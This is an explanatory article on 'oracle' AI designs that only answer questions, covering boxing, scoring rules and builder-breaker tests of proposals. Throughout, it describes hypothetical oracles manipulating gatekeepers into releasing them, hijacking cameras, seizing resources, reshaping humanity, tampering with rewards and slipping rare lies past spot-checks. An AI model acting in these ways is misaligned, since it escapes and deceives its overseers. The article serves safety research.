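# Finding how a safety design fails: the case of AI systems that only answer questions in text

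## What a text-only oracle is and why people proposed it

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. A person types a question, and the system returns some text or a number. It does not send email, spend money or operate equipment. People proposed oracles as a way to get the benefit of a very capable AI without the danger of letting it act on its own. Critics found several ways in which even this could end badly. Designers responded with modified oracles, and critics then looked for problems in those too.

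By 2008 people had reinvented the idea often enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, discussed what they usually say about it in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under his essay that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety it would provide, because Bostrom thought it might be important. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main early treatment, defined an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". It examined various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

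### Agents, misalignment and boxes

People usually contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses its outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A chess program is a small-scale agent, since it picks the move that leads, as far as it can calculate, to a win. It would win just as many games if it only printed "knight to f3" and a person moved the piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "AI agents" in a looser, commercial sense, for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. That sense concerns how much freedom a system has and leaves open how it chooses what to do. An oracle is not an agent in the commercial sense, but it can be one in the chess program's sense, depending on how its designers build it, and much of the trouble with oracles starts with that choice.

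*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as the case where a system's outputs systematically steer decisions toward outcomes that developers and users did not intend. Its present-day example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they like to hear. If someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed drug and it replies that this sounds like a brave decision, the chatbot is misaligned even though it has only produced text.

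Confinement, or "boxing", means limiting the ways a system can influence the world. The simple version is a computer in a locked room with no network connection, one keyboard and one screen. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong's companion paper to the 2012 article, imagines a stricter version in which a metal cage that blocks radio signals is surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an AI without limbs cannot break down a wall, but it might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light.

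### Why the idea appeals

An actuator is any part through which a machine acts on its surroundings, such as a motor, a valve, or a login to a bank account. An oracle has none, which removes a whole class of disasters. A superhuman AI with access to a factory, for example, would have countless physical ways to escape its box. Armstrong counts the lack of actuators as a real gain, even though he thinks people would remain easy to manipulate.

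An oracle also leaves a person between its answer and any action. If it answers that a certain compound should slow a disease, a chemist has to read the answer, make the compound and test it before any patient takes it, and the chemist can refuse or ask a colleague first. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims in the world by itself. He argues that anyone who means to keep a genie under strong physical containment may do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But he also holds that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle good enough to design anything could design a sovereign, so the restriction removes direct action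 but not the underlying ability.

Armstrong argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI because its designers have less to specify. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put its own values into the machine, and the resulting machines would differ. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as one that stays in the box and answers accurately. Because that description is far shorter than a full statement of anyone's values, he infers that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build, though he does not want readers to take the estimate too literally.

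This inference depends on the description really being short. Yudkowsky had already objected that "answer the programmers' questions as the programmers meant them, and otherwise do nothing to the world" sounds brief only to a human listener, who fills in the meaning without noticing. A running computer warms the room and its disk drive slightly shakes the floor, so it cannot literally have no effects, and somebody has to specify which effects count. A weaker form of Armstrong's comparison probably still holds, in that rival groups would agree more about accurate answers than about the good life, but this does not imply that any of them could define "accurate answers" for a machine.

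An oracle's answers would be useful because much of what people hope to get from a very capable AI is knowledge, such as which of two thousand molecules to try, whether a proof has a gap, or how many beds a hospital will need in January. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work among the uses of a system that only predicts, and add that it could check other AI systems' proposed actions for danger. Narrow oracles with superhuman skill are already common, and Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example.

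### The channel that no box can close

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is perfect and identifies one remaining problem, which is that the AI can affect the world through its answers. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had made the same point nine years earlier: "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." Similarly, a program playing postal chess acts through the person who moves the pieces for it.

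Engineering cannot close this channel, because an oracle is useful only if its answers can change what people do. A hospital asks about January so that it can hire nurses, postpone operations or open a ward. A designer can only try to shape the oracle's influence on such decisions.

A text-only oracle with an aim of its own, and enough skill, might manipulate its gatekeepers into releasing it. Armstrong reports five informal games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would receive ten dollars if they kept him in. In three of the games, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out by argument alone. These results refute the claim that nobody would ever give in, but five games between humans for ten dollars are almost no evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would.

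An oracle can also go wrong without manipulating anyone. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that gives public advice to both an attacker and a defender. They point out that an oracle's advice can change the situation it is about. They also repeat the 2012 warning that isolation offers little guarantee if the system inside is misaligned.

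### Three systems that share one name

Writers use "oracle" to mean different things. Armstrong and O'Rourke model it as an agent that maximises a reward and would escape if it could. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a system that makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals. These descriptions are nearly opposite, so an argument against one may not apply to the other. At least three designs are called oracles, and the hospital example can show how they differ.

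One kind of text-only oracle has the goal of answering correctly. Asked how many beds a hospital will need, it chooses the number it expects to be right. It is an agent in the same sense as a chess program, except that its moves are text and it wins by giving a correct answer. This goal may be less harmless than it sounds, because the system could also make its answer correct by influencing what the hospital does.

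Another is a system that searches for plans, called a planning oracle or tool AI. If the hospital asks how to avoid running out of beds, the system generates many courses of action, estimates the results of each, ranks them by the standard in the question and prints the best. The system may have no goal that depends on anyone following the plan, but the plan still comes from a search for outcomes, and people carry it out.

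The remaining design is a system trained only to predict. Its developers fit it to a fixed body of past data so that it gives high probability to what occurred, and nothing in the training depends on what its answers later cause. It predicts the number of beds much as a weather model predicts tomorrow's temperature. Bengio and colleagues call such a system disinterested. They distinguish predicting agents, including their plans and lies, from being an agent that predicts in order to get something. In their account, older work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They want to contain the training itself, so that preferences about the world are unlikely to form at all.

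Yudkowsky's essay gives the standard reason to doubt that this is possible. Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and to find them a system must decide what to think about, what information to gather and which methods to use. Something in the system must be optimising strongly for good answers, and he sees little difference between that and having a goal. He suggests that people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like wanting anything. He is surely right that the optimisation has to happen somewhere, but it is less clear that the finished system must have a preference about the world. A weather model is the result of a great deal of optimisation and has no preference about whether it rains. Neither the essay nor this analogy establishes whether the same could be true of a system that contains as much information about people as a weather model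 does about air pressure.

### Scoring a forecast so that honesty pays

The standard way to get truthful numbers from an oracle that tries to maximize its score is to use a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its real belief.

Squared error is the simplest case. Say the oracle believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and it reports some number *p*. The outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the penalty is the square of the gap between outcome and report. By the oracle's own lights the expected penalty is

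0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*².

The table shows this calculation for four possible reports. It also shows the result for a rule that looks just as natural, where the penalty is the unsquared gap.

| Report *p* | Expected penalty, squared gap | Expected penalty, plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the real belief) | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

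An honest report gets the lowest expected penalty when the penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, but when the penalty is the gap itself, the oracle does best by claiming to be certain of rain. The second rule therefore rewards exaggeration and is not proper.

Squaring works because the expected penalty for a forecaster with belief *q* equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term measures how uncertain the weather is and does not depend on *p*. The second is zero only when *p* = *q*. In the general definition given by Oesterheld and colleagues, *S*(*p*, *q*) is the expected score of reporting *p* when the true probabilities are *q*, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if the honest report always scores strictly higher than every other report. The logarithmic score, which is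 the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

All of this assumes that *q* stays fixed while *p* varies, which is true for rain. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that earlier work on scoring rules assumed the same of every event, including those, like share prices, that change when people read a forecast. If the report can change *q*, the forecaster can influence the term *q*(1 − *q*).

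### Where the AI systems of late 2026 stand

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin close to the pure predictor. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, using the logarithmic score with its sign reversed as the penalty. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks grade them, and training strengthens whatever earned good grades. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding answers for their effect on the people who grade them favours answers that steer the reader. A chatbot with no tools is still the closest system to an oracle in daily use, but many models now also act. Naru News' *An AI agent has the same kind of brain* (2026) uses a hotel search to explain that the model still writes text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format. A surrounding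 program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. A program that simply follows instructions can therefore take the place of the oracle's human reader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that such agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and that they are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models running as chatbots.

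## How researchers test a design by looking for ways it fails

Much of what people know about the weaknesses of oracles comes from attempts to break proposed designs on paper. A designer describes a proposal precisely enough for others to work out what it would do. A critic then looks for a failure mode, a specific sequence of steps by which the design leads to harm while working as specified. The designer responds with a repair, a change meant to remove that failure mode, and the critic examines the new version. This continues until nobody can break the latest version or the designer has no repairs left.

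*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* recommends the procedure as training for people who want to work on AI safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Its worked example starts with an oracle that only makes predictions, which its builder hopes will leave it no reason to act against anyone. The breaker replies that a rival company might release a dangerous agent six months later, and the safe oracle would not prevent that. The builder then trains the oracle to warn of such releases and to advise on how to persuade the rival to stop. This makes the oracle more useful but also involves it in persuasion, the kind of influence that worries critics of oracles, so the breaker would probably attack that next.

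The exercise also includes advice on playing honestly. A breaker should find one or two fatal flaws in the proposal and leave out far-fetched ones. A builder whose proposal has grown to 37 conditions should scrap it. Both should show their work to other people, because anyone can build a system that they cannot break themselves, a rule known in computer security as Schneier's law.

### An oracle put through several rounds

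*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* applies the procedure to oracles at greater length. A consequentialist here is an agent that will use any output that serves its objective, including one that manipulates people. The post begins with a system that just tries to predict well, and each later version repairs the one before.

| Version of the oracle | Failure mode |
|---|---|
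| It picks the predictions that will prove most accurate. | Asked to predict what a camera will record, it takes control of the camera and feeds it a blank signal forever. |
| It predicts what would have happened if it had never given any answer. | It can still affect the world by other routes, for example by altering its own internal activity to hack the computer it runs on. |
| Developers train it on a set of past data and never act on its answers during training. | If it is general enough, it can work out that people will act on its answers later, and it may then choose answers for their effects. |

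The post has only two question marks where the next repair should go. It adds that training might produce a system that pursues something other than accurate prediction, in which case even a perfectly stated objective would not help.

Readers then proposed further failures in the comments. One pointed out that an oracle might help create a second oracle if each could then improve the other's score. The author replied that the oracle should care only about its current prediction, and added this condition to the post. The reader then described an oracle that begins an answer, waits for the second oracle to take over the world, and then finishes the answer. The author agreed that this seemed right and said the design assumed nobody would look at a partial answer. The scenario is outlandish, and releasing each answer all at once would help prevent it, but the author had worked through several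 rounds alone without noticing that the design needed either condition.

### The Friendly AI Game

An earlier version of the procedure was *The Friendly AI Game*, which appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in 2011. "Friendly AI" was then the usual name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. At a meeting in London, someone had suggested an AI that cared only about a small geographical area. Another person replied that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. The game invited readers to keep suggesting designs and pointing out how they would fail.

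A player proposes a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number that the AI tries to maximize. The player must state the function as formally, or at least as accurately, as they can. Other players then explain why a superhuman intelligence with that utility function would do something hideous. The first entry was an oracle whose only goal was to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and players raised several objections to it.

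In another entry, the AI may do nothing that its designer would disapprove of, and it checks each plan with a simulated copy of the designer. A critic objected that the AI would need approval even to ask for approval, so it could never start. The proposer exempted asking for approval from the rule. Someone then suggested that a plan might happen to contain words that would make the simulated designer approve anything. The proposer answered that the designer would never approve a deliberate attempt to build such a plan. But the AI has to think of a plan before submitting it, so the critic asked whether the designer would also have to approve each step of that thinking, which would lead to an endless regress. The proposer offered to treat requests for approval as automatically approved, but was not sure that this solved the problem.

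Even if a utility function survived every attack, the game's author would not consider it proven safe or endorse building an AI with it. The author also worried that players might keep adding conditions to meet each objection until they believed that a long enough list of special cases would solve the whole problem. The author thought it more likely that players would see one naive suggestion after another fail and conclude that the problem was hard.

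### Showing a neutral judge

Players of such a game can keep arguing about what a proposal meant. Yudkowsky suggested a stricter standard in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He was answering Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who favoured AI that only suggests plans. Yudkowsky asked the designer to replace the vague parts of a proposal with mathematics, and promised that once the design was clear enough, he would show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong.

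He wants a judge because he found that most designers, when shown a failure, reply that of course they meant something else. His exception is Marcus Hutter, who had defined an ideal reward-seeking AI called AIXI in exact equations. After some discussion with Yudkowsky's colleagues, Hutter accepted that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of the button that delivers its reward. He could hardly claim to have meant something else, because anyone could check the equations.

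The standard is useful because it prevents a designer from silently fixing a proposal while defending it. It is harder to apply to a trained system, because developers can write down the training procedure exactly and still not know what the system will do. Yudkowsky is confident that he could break any specification, but this is a prediction that researchers would have to test on each new design.

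### A builder and a breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, adapted the procedure to trained systems. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video could also look good if the actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The developers therefore want to add a "reporter", a part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using what the predictor has computed.

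In each round a builder and a breaker take the following steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would not produce the bad reporter.

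The builder begins by training the reporter only on easy scenes, where people know what happened. The breaker responds with a reporter that says whatever a person watching the video would believe. This reporter and an honest one give the same answers in every easy scene, so training could produce either one. But only the honest one would report tampering that people cannot see.

The builder then asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the wrong answer, and training penalises it. So the breaker proposes a reporter that reasons like a thorough observer and checks all hundred. It does well in training but still fails when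 the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows. In further rounds, the builder proposes giving people AI assistants to help them learn such facts, and the breaker replies that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

To win, the breaker has to show that the system understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew it was wrong. This rules out borderline cases where reasonable people might disagree about whether the system failed. The breaker need not show that the test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues let the predictor reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked facts with probabilities attached, although they expect real systems to be much messier. They argue that if a training method fails in such a simple case, it would be strange to rely on it in complicated ones.

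### Assuming that a harmful output exists

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the even more pessimistic assumption that a harmful answer exists, without estimating how persuasive an oracle might be. They examine only whether an oracle with a given design would choose that answer. In their model, the oracle chooses one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*, where *e* is an answer that eventually leads to its release. Release earns the highest possible reward and every other output earns less, so an oracle that maximises its reward chooses *e*.

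Researchers justify testing a design against the hardest case by arguing that a design that is safe there will also be safe in easier cases. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this reasoning with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening.

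The same essay warns that people often confuse this reason for assuming the worst with others. If an AI is looking for a way past its overseers, a single gap may be enough, and ten clever people checking its plans would probably miss something. The training process, however, is not trying to harm anyone, so what matters is how common unsafe models are among those it might produce. If half of them were safe, there would be about an even chance of getting a safe one.

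The same failure story can be a stronger objection to one oracle design than to another. When an oracle searches all possible answers for the one with the highest score, a critic only has to show that some harmful answer scores highest. When developers fit a predictor to past data, a critic who describes a scheming predictor must also give some reason to expect training to produce it.

### Failure analysis in engineering

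Engineers have a much older procedure with a similar name, failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the effects. In NASA's version, the team traces the effects from the part to the larger system and then to the whole mission. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the procedure for all branches of the department, and the international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), includes examples from software and services.

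The team also gives each failure scores, which the arguments about oracles usually lack. The scores rate how likely the failure is, how serious its effects would be, and how well the process can detect or prevent it, with a higher number meaning more risk. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to work on first. If each score runs from 1 to 10, a rare disaster might score 2 for likelihood, 10 for severity and 5 for detection, which gives 100. A frequent nuisance that scores 10, 2 and 5 also gives 100. The scores are only rankings, so the equal products do not show that the two risks are equally bad.

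The scores can also be badly wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* examined how well such an analysis worked for a hospital's use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams left out missed doses, the failure that staff had reported most often. Their scores for likelihood and severity were much higher than the hospital's incident records suggested and showed no significant correlation with them. The teams were studying a routine process with years of records, and nobody has comparable records for a superhuman oracle, so a numerical score for one of its failure modes would probably be little better than a guess.

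The engineering method also assumes a different kind of failure, in which a part stops doing what its designer intended, as when a valve sticks. More reliable parts make that kind of failure less likely. But an oracle that takes over a camera to make its prediction come true is doing exactly what its specification rewards, so more reliable parts would only make it better at taking over the camera.

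A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer bears the burden of making it. Operators in industries such as nuclear power already write safety cases, and since about 2024 researchers have drafted them for AI systems. Searching for failure modes can test such an argument, because a plausible account of how the system could fail usually shows which premise is false. But a list of repaired failures is not a safety case, because it doesn't cover failures that nobody has looked for.

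### What one failure story proves

A safety claim usually covers every situation in which people might use the design, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. Christiano describes working this way in *My research methodology* (2021). He rejects a method for aligning AI as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which the method leads an AI to deceive people and resist correction, whether or not he believes the story will happen.

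He does need each story to be consistent, and working out the details can rule out a failure as well as reveal one. In one story, an AI learned to predict videos by simulating the world almost atom by atom. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. The method he was testing survived only until he found that it faced the same difficulty if the AI used a coarser simulation with concepts unfamiliar to people.

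Researchers have not agreed on how strange a story can be and still count against a design. When a reader asked Christiano where his limit was, he answered that plausibility was a matter of degree and that he saw no need for a firm limit. This is a weakness, because two careful people can agree on every step of a story and still disagree about whether it refutes the design. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment research is easiest to evaluate when experiments or formal methods can check it. Stories about superhuman oracles can seldom be checked in either way, so much depends on judgement.

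Even a sound story about how a design fails also doesn't show how likely the failure is. Estimating that requires knowing how likely each step is and how many other routes lead to the same harm. A critic who finds five failure modes in one design and two in another may have spent longer on the first. But ignoring failures because each is unlikely would be a mistake. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* presents a hypothetical set of a hundred such scenarios, including one in which a terrorist joins the team that labels an AI's training data. If the scenarios were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

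### Whether a critic can always win

People often complain that this method is unfair, because a critic with enough imagination can always describe another way for a design to fail. *Chaining the evil genie* develops this complaint into an argument. Its example starts with an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A critic says the AI would kill everyone for raw material. A newcomer suggests forbidding it to displease people, and the critic replies that it would inject them with drugs that make them happy. When the newcomer forbids injections, the critic says it would use knockout gas instead. By then, people usually conclude that the whole approach is hopeless.

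The essay replies that this conclusion assumes the chance of a successful AI takeover stays above some high level no matter how many constraints designers add. It calls this hidden premise the unbeatability hypothesis. If the premise is false, each repair might reduce the chance, say from 99 per cent to 90 and then to 80, and repairing the design would be more like debugging a program. The essay points out that conquering the world without causing a single death is much harder than conquering it by any means available. It challenges critics to find a loophole, guess the next repair, get around that too, and then ask whether their final plan is still as easy as the original.

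This is right that a series of broken proposals does not show that every possible proposal will break. But the percentages are only illustrations, and whether a repair lowers the risk depends on how capable the system is. Closing nine of ten routes helps a great deal if the AI can barely manage any of them, but very little if it can easily use the tenth. Constraints can also make an AI less useful. A commenter objected that an AI that considers only the next minute would be bad at long-term planning, which is something people want from advanced AI.

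Christiano had heard the same complaint from people who thought that every algorithm must fail under some conditions. Mostly on intuition, he put the chance of finding a strategy that survives his test at 25 to 50 per cent, and he counted feasibility among his biggest concerns. If no strategy could survive, he hoped that the failure stories would together explain why. Developers could still use that explanation to identify which assumptions about the world they have to rely on. If a strategy did survive, he would want people to build and test it, since he expects the evidence for it to be, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it.

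### Repairs that block one route and repairs that remove the motive

The paperclip game goes on for so long because each repair bans an action without removing the reason for it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the pattern. Suppose an AI ranks plan *X* highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything like *X*. The AI may then prefer a very similar plan that narrowly avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the new plan may be just as dangerous. The banned plan probably scored well because of what it achieved, and a close variant can achieve the same thing.

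In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, designers can change an oracle's reward instead of banning the answers that would lead to its release. Say an oracle gets 6 points for a correct answer and 10 for being released, and a thousand answers would lead to its release. If its designers ban 999 of them, it gives the remaining one. If they stop rewarding release, it has no reason to give any of the thousand, and the designers don't need to know what those answers are.

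Designers can easily overestimate how much of the motive they have removed. *Chaining the evil genie* suggests giving the paperclip AI a bounded goal, such as a billion paperclips and no more, so that it gains nothing from converting the rest of the planet. But the essay notes that the AI might still take over the world to eliminate the small chance that someone would switch it off before it finished. Changing the reward also works only if the finished system pursues that reward, which training does not guarantee.

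Blocking can also work if designers list what the system may do and forbid everything else. They can think carefully about what would happen if an oracle answered "yes" or "no", but they cannot read every possible essay in advance to find the dangerous ones.

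## An oracle that wants its answers to be correct

The simplest oracle to specify is a very capable agent whose only goal is to answer correctly. The opening entry in *The Friendly AI Game* was such an oracle, designed to answer yes-or-no questions written in a formal language. The proposer called it a kind of super-Watson, after the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Other players soon found ways it could cause a catastrophe. Some of these follow from the oracle's goal, and others could happen even if it had no goal.

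### Failures that come from the goal

One player imagined asking the oracle whether the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42. The oracle replies that the question is tricky and that it will first have to turn the solar system into computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The specification permits this because its only criterion is a correct answer, with no limit on the resources or time used to find one.

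Asking easier questions would not necessarily prevent the problem. Like the paperclip AI with a bounded goal, an oracle that is 99.9 per cent sure of its answer still has a reason to keep checking it. It can raise its expected score only by reducing the remaining 0.1 per cent of doubt, and more computers and better instruments would help it do that.

The oracle could also improve its results by changing the people who ask the questions. One player suggested that it would alter them to ask easy questions as fast as possible. Another imagined it taking control of humanity and creating a culture where people breed to the brink of starvation and ask it very simple questions five times a day as a quasi-religious duty. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had already mentioned a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny questions.

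The goal covers every question the oracle will ever receive, and nothing in the specification stops the oracle from influencing which questions those are. Suppose it now gets 100 hard questions a day and answers 80 of them correctly. If eight billion people each asked it five trivial questions a day, it could give 40 billion correct answers. Scoring the oracle on the percentage it gets right would not help, because easy questions would also raise that percentage, from 80 to nearly 100.

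### Failures that come from the users

A thought experiment can separate these failures from the users' own. Suppose the oracle were replaced with an enormous book that already contains the correct answer to every question. The book has no goals, so it would not try to use the solar system's resources or influence who reads it, and the failures above would disappear. Any remaining harm would come from what people do with correct answers.

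A player called prase gave the clearest example, in which a villain asks how to destroy the world and follows the answer. The book would serve the villain just as well. The specification allows this because it requires correct answers for everyone, regardless of what they do with them. Another player pointed to an earlier story of an oracle going badly wrong, "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which a home computer starts telling people how to do whatever they ask, including how to commit crimes. Such questions need more than a yes or no, so they go beyond the original entry, but a patient user could probably get much of the same advice by asking many short questions.

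Misuse also weakens Armstrong's argument that rival groups would describe a safe oracle in the same way. Each group might want accurate answers from its own oracle, but none would want a rival's oracle to explain how to build a weapon. An oracle that refuses harmful requests needs a standard of harm, and the groups would disagree about that standard much as they do about other values.

In prase's next example, a philosopher asks for the meaning of life, and the oracle's extremely persuasive answer convinces most people that life is worthless. The cause of this harm depends on how the designers define "correct". If the answer is true and would have the same effect when printed in the book, the harm comes from the information and its readers. But people cannot check this answer the way they can check a sum. If the oracle's score depends on whether people accept its answer, its goal rewards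 persuasiveness, and the failure comes from that goal.

### Whether bad advice is a specific failure

In another of prase's examples, the oracle does excellent work for years and earns so much trust that people let it answer less formal questions, such as how to maximise human utility. They follow its advice, but nobody has noticed a mistake in the definition of human utility. A player called AlexMennen objected that this was the main difficulty of friendly AI in general, not a specific way for the oracle to go wrong.

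prase agreed, and explained that the aim had only been to show that restricting an AI to communication does not make it safe. prase then supplied a more specific story. The oracle announces that human utility is highest when everyone becomes a "happiness automaton", and that people have a moral duty to do this to others by force. Most people believe it, because its earlier answers proved true and its PowerPoint presentations are very neat. They defeat the minority who resist, and humanity happily dies out.

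AlexMennen had a point, because an autonomous AI with the same mistaken definition could impose the same future without persuading anyone. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer an autonomous AI to an oracle, but it does refute the claim that an AI is safe as long as it only produces text. In the longer story, people also learn to trust the oracle on questions they can check and then extend that trust to a question they cannot, which is a problem particular to oracles. Designers could try to fix this by forbidding people to act on untested kinds of answers, but that would rule out some of the most valuable ones.

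### Confinement, ignorance and better motives

*Thinking inside the box* examined the main ways of controlling an oracle, and Armstrong reviewed them more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Physical confinement could stop the oracle from building machines to take over the solar system, but it would not stop people from acting on its answers, or a gatekeeper from releasing it, as some did in the role-playing games. Armstrong adds that an oracle might gain power without leaving the box, by giving people a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw or by becoming so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

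Designers can also limit what the oracle knows. Armstrong considers it most useful to reset the oracle after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. His second choice is to run it inside several layers of simulated computers, which might help if the oracle is highly technical and answers only technical questions. He expects less from restricting the information it receives, because the questions reveal so much. If someone asks whether a vaccine will work against a new strain, for example, the oracle learns that there is a new strain and that people have a vaccine. A superintelligence could infer far more, and people could not calculate how much they had revealed. Withholding information also makes an oracle less useful, since it cannot forecast demand for hospital beds without data about the hospital.

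People could also test the oracle's answers. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand answers. They would have to choose these at random after the oracle had replied, because it might behave differently if it knew which answers they would check. If all thousand were correct, they could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.3 per cent. But this would give little protection against an oracle that told one carefully chosen lie in a million answers, which they would have only a one in a thousand chance of catching.

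Armstrong expects the most progress from shaping the oracle's goals, but he finds problems with every way of doing it. One way is to write rules. Even "stay in the box" requires a definition of the oracle that includes modified copies of its code, and a definition of leaving that allows waste heat to escape but forbids the oracle to build a laser. Training with human feedback avoids writing these definitions, but the trainers cannot be sure what the oracle has learned. It also teaches the oracle which responses make people reward it, which helps it learn to manipulate them. The last option is to give the oracle an explicit utility function, which would be easier to check. But Armstrong thinks that anyone who could write a safe one for an oracle could probably write one for an unrestricted AI, and so would not need the box.

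He concludes that physical confinement is necessary but not enough, and that the other methods are "variously insufficient, problematic, or even downright dangerous". He still favours combining them, which helps most when they fail for different reasons. But several depend on people behaving sensibly, so a persuasive enough oracle might defeat more than one at once.

### Caring only about the current question

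A more direct repair for the easy-questions failure is to make the oracle give less weight to later questions. Armstrong suggests a high discount rate, which makes a reward count for less the longer it is delayed. Suppose each day's delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. If reshaping humanity took a year, the resulting 40 billion correct answers a day would be worth less than a millionth of an answer today. But if it took ninety days, they would be worth about 3 million answers a day, far more than the oracle's present 80. The safe discount rate therefore depends on how quickly the oracle could take over, which its designers do not know. They can avoid the problem by giving later questions no weight.

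| Failure | What happens if the oracle cares only about the current question |
|---|---|
| It changes people so that they ask easy questions. | It no longer has a reason to do this. |
| It answers honestly for years to gain trust for a later lie. | It no longer has a reason to do this either. |
| It takes over resources to compute an answer. | It may still do this, because the extra resources could improve the current answer. |
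| It gives a convincing answer instead of a correct one. | This remains if its score depends on people's judgement. |
| A villain follows its instructions. | This remains. |

A forecasting oracle might also still try to make its current forecast come true.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this repair that also deals with the takeover of outside resources. The design, called Boxed Myopic AI, prints text on a screen in a sealed room, where a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each session has a time limit. Opening the door ends the session early, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining steps. The AI chooses its outputs to maximise its total reward for the current session only. It cannot influence the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards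 are final, so gaining outside power would not increase them.

The AI also has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might instead believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It might then try to trick the operator into doing something outside that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen.

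To favour the harmless belief, the designers make the AI give less initial weight to models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens during a session. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

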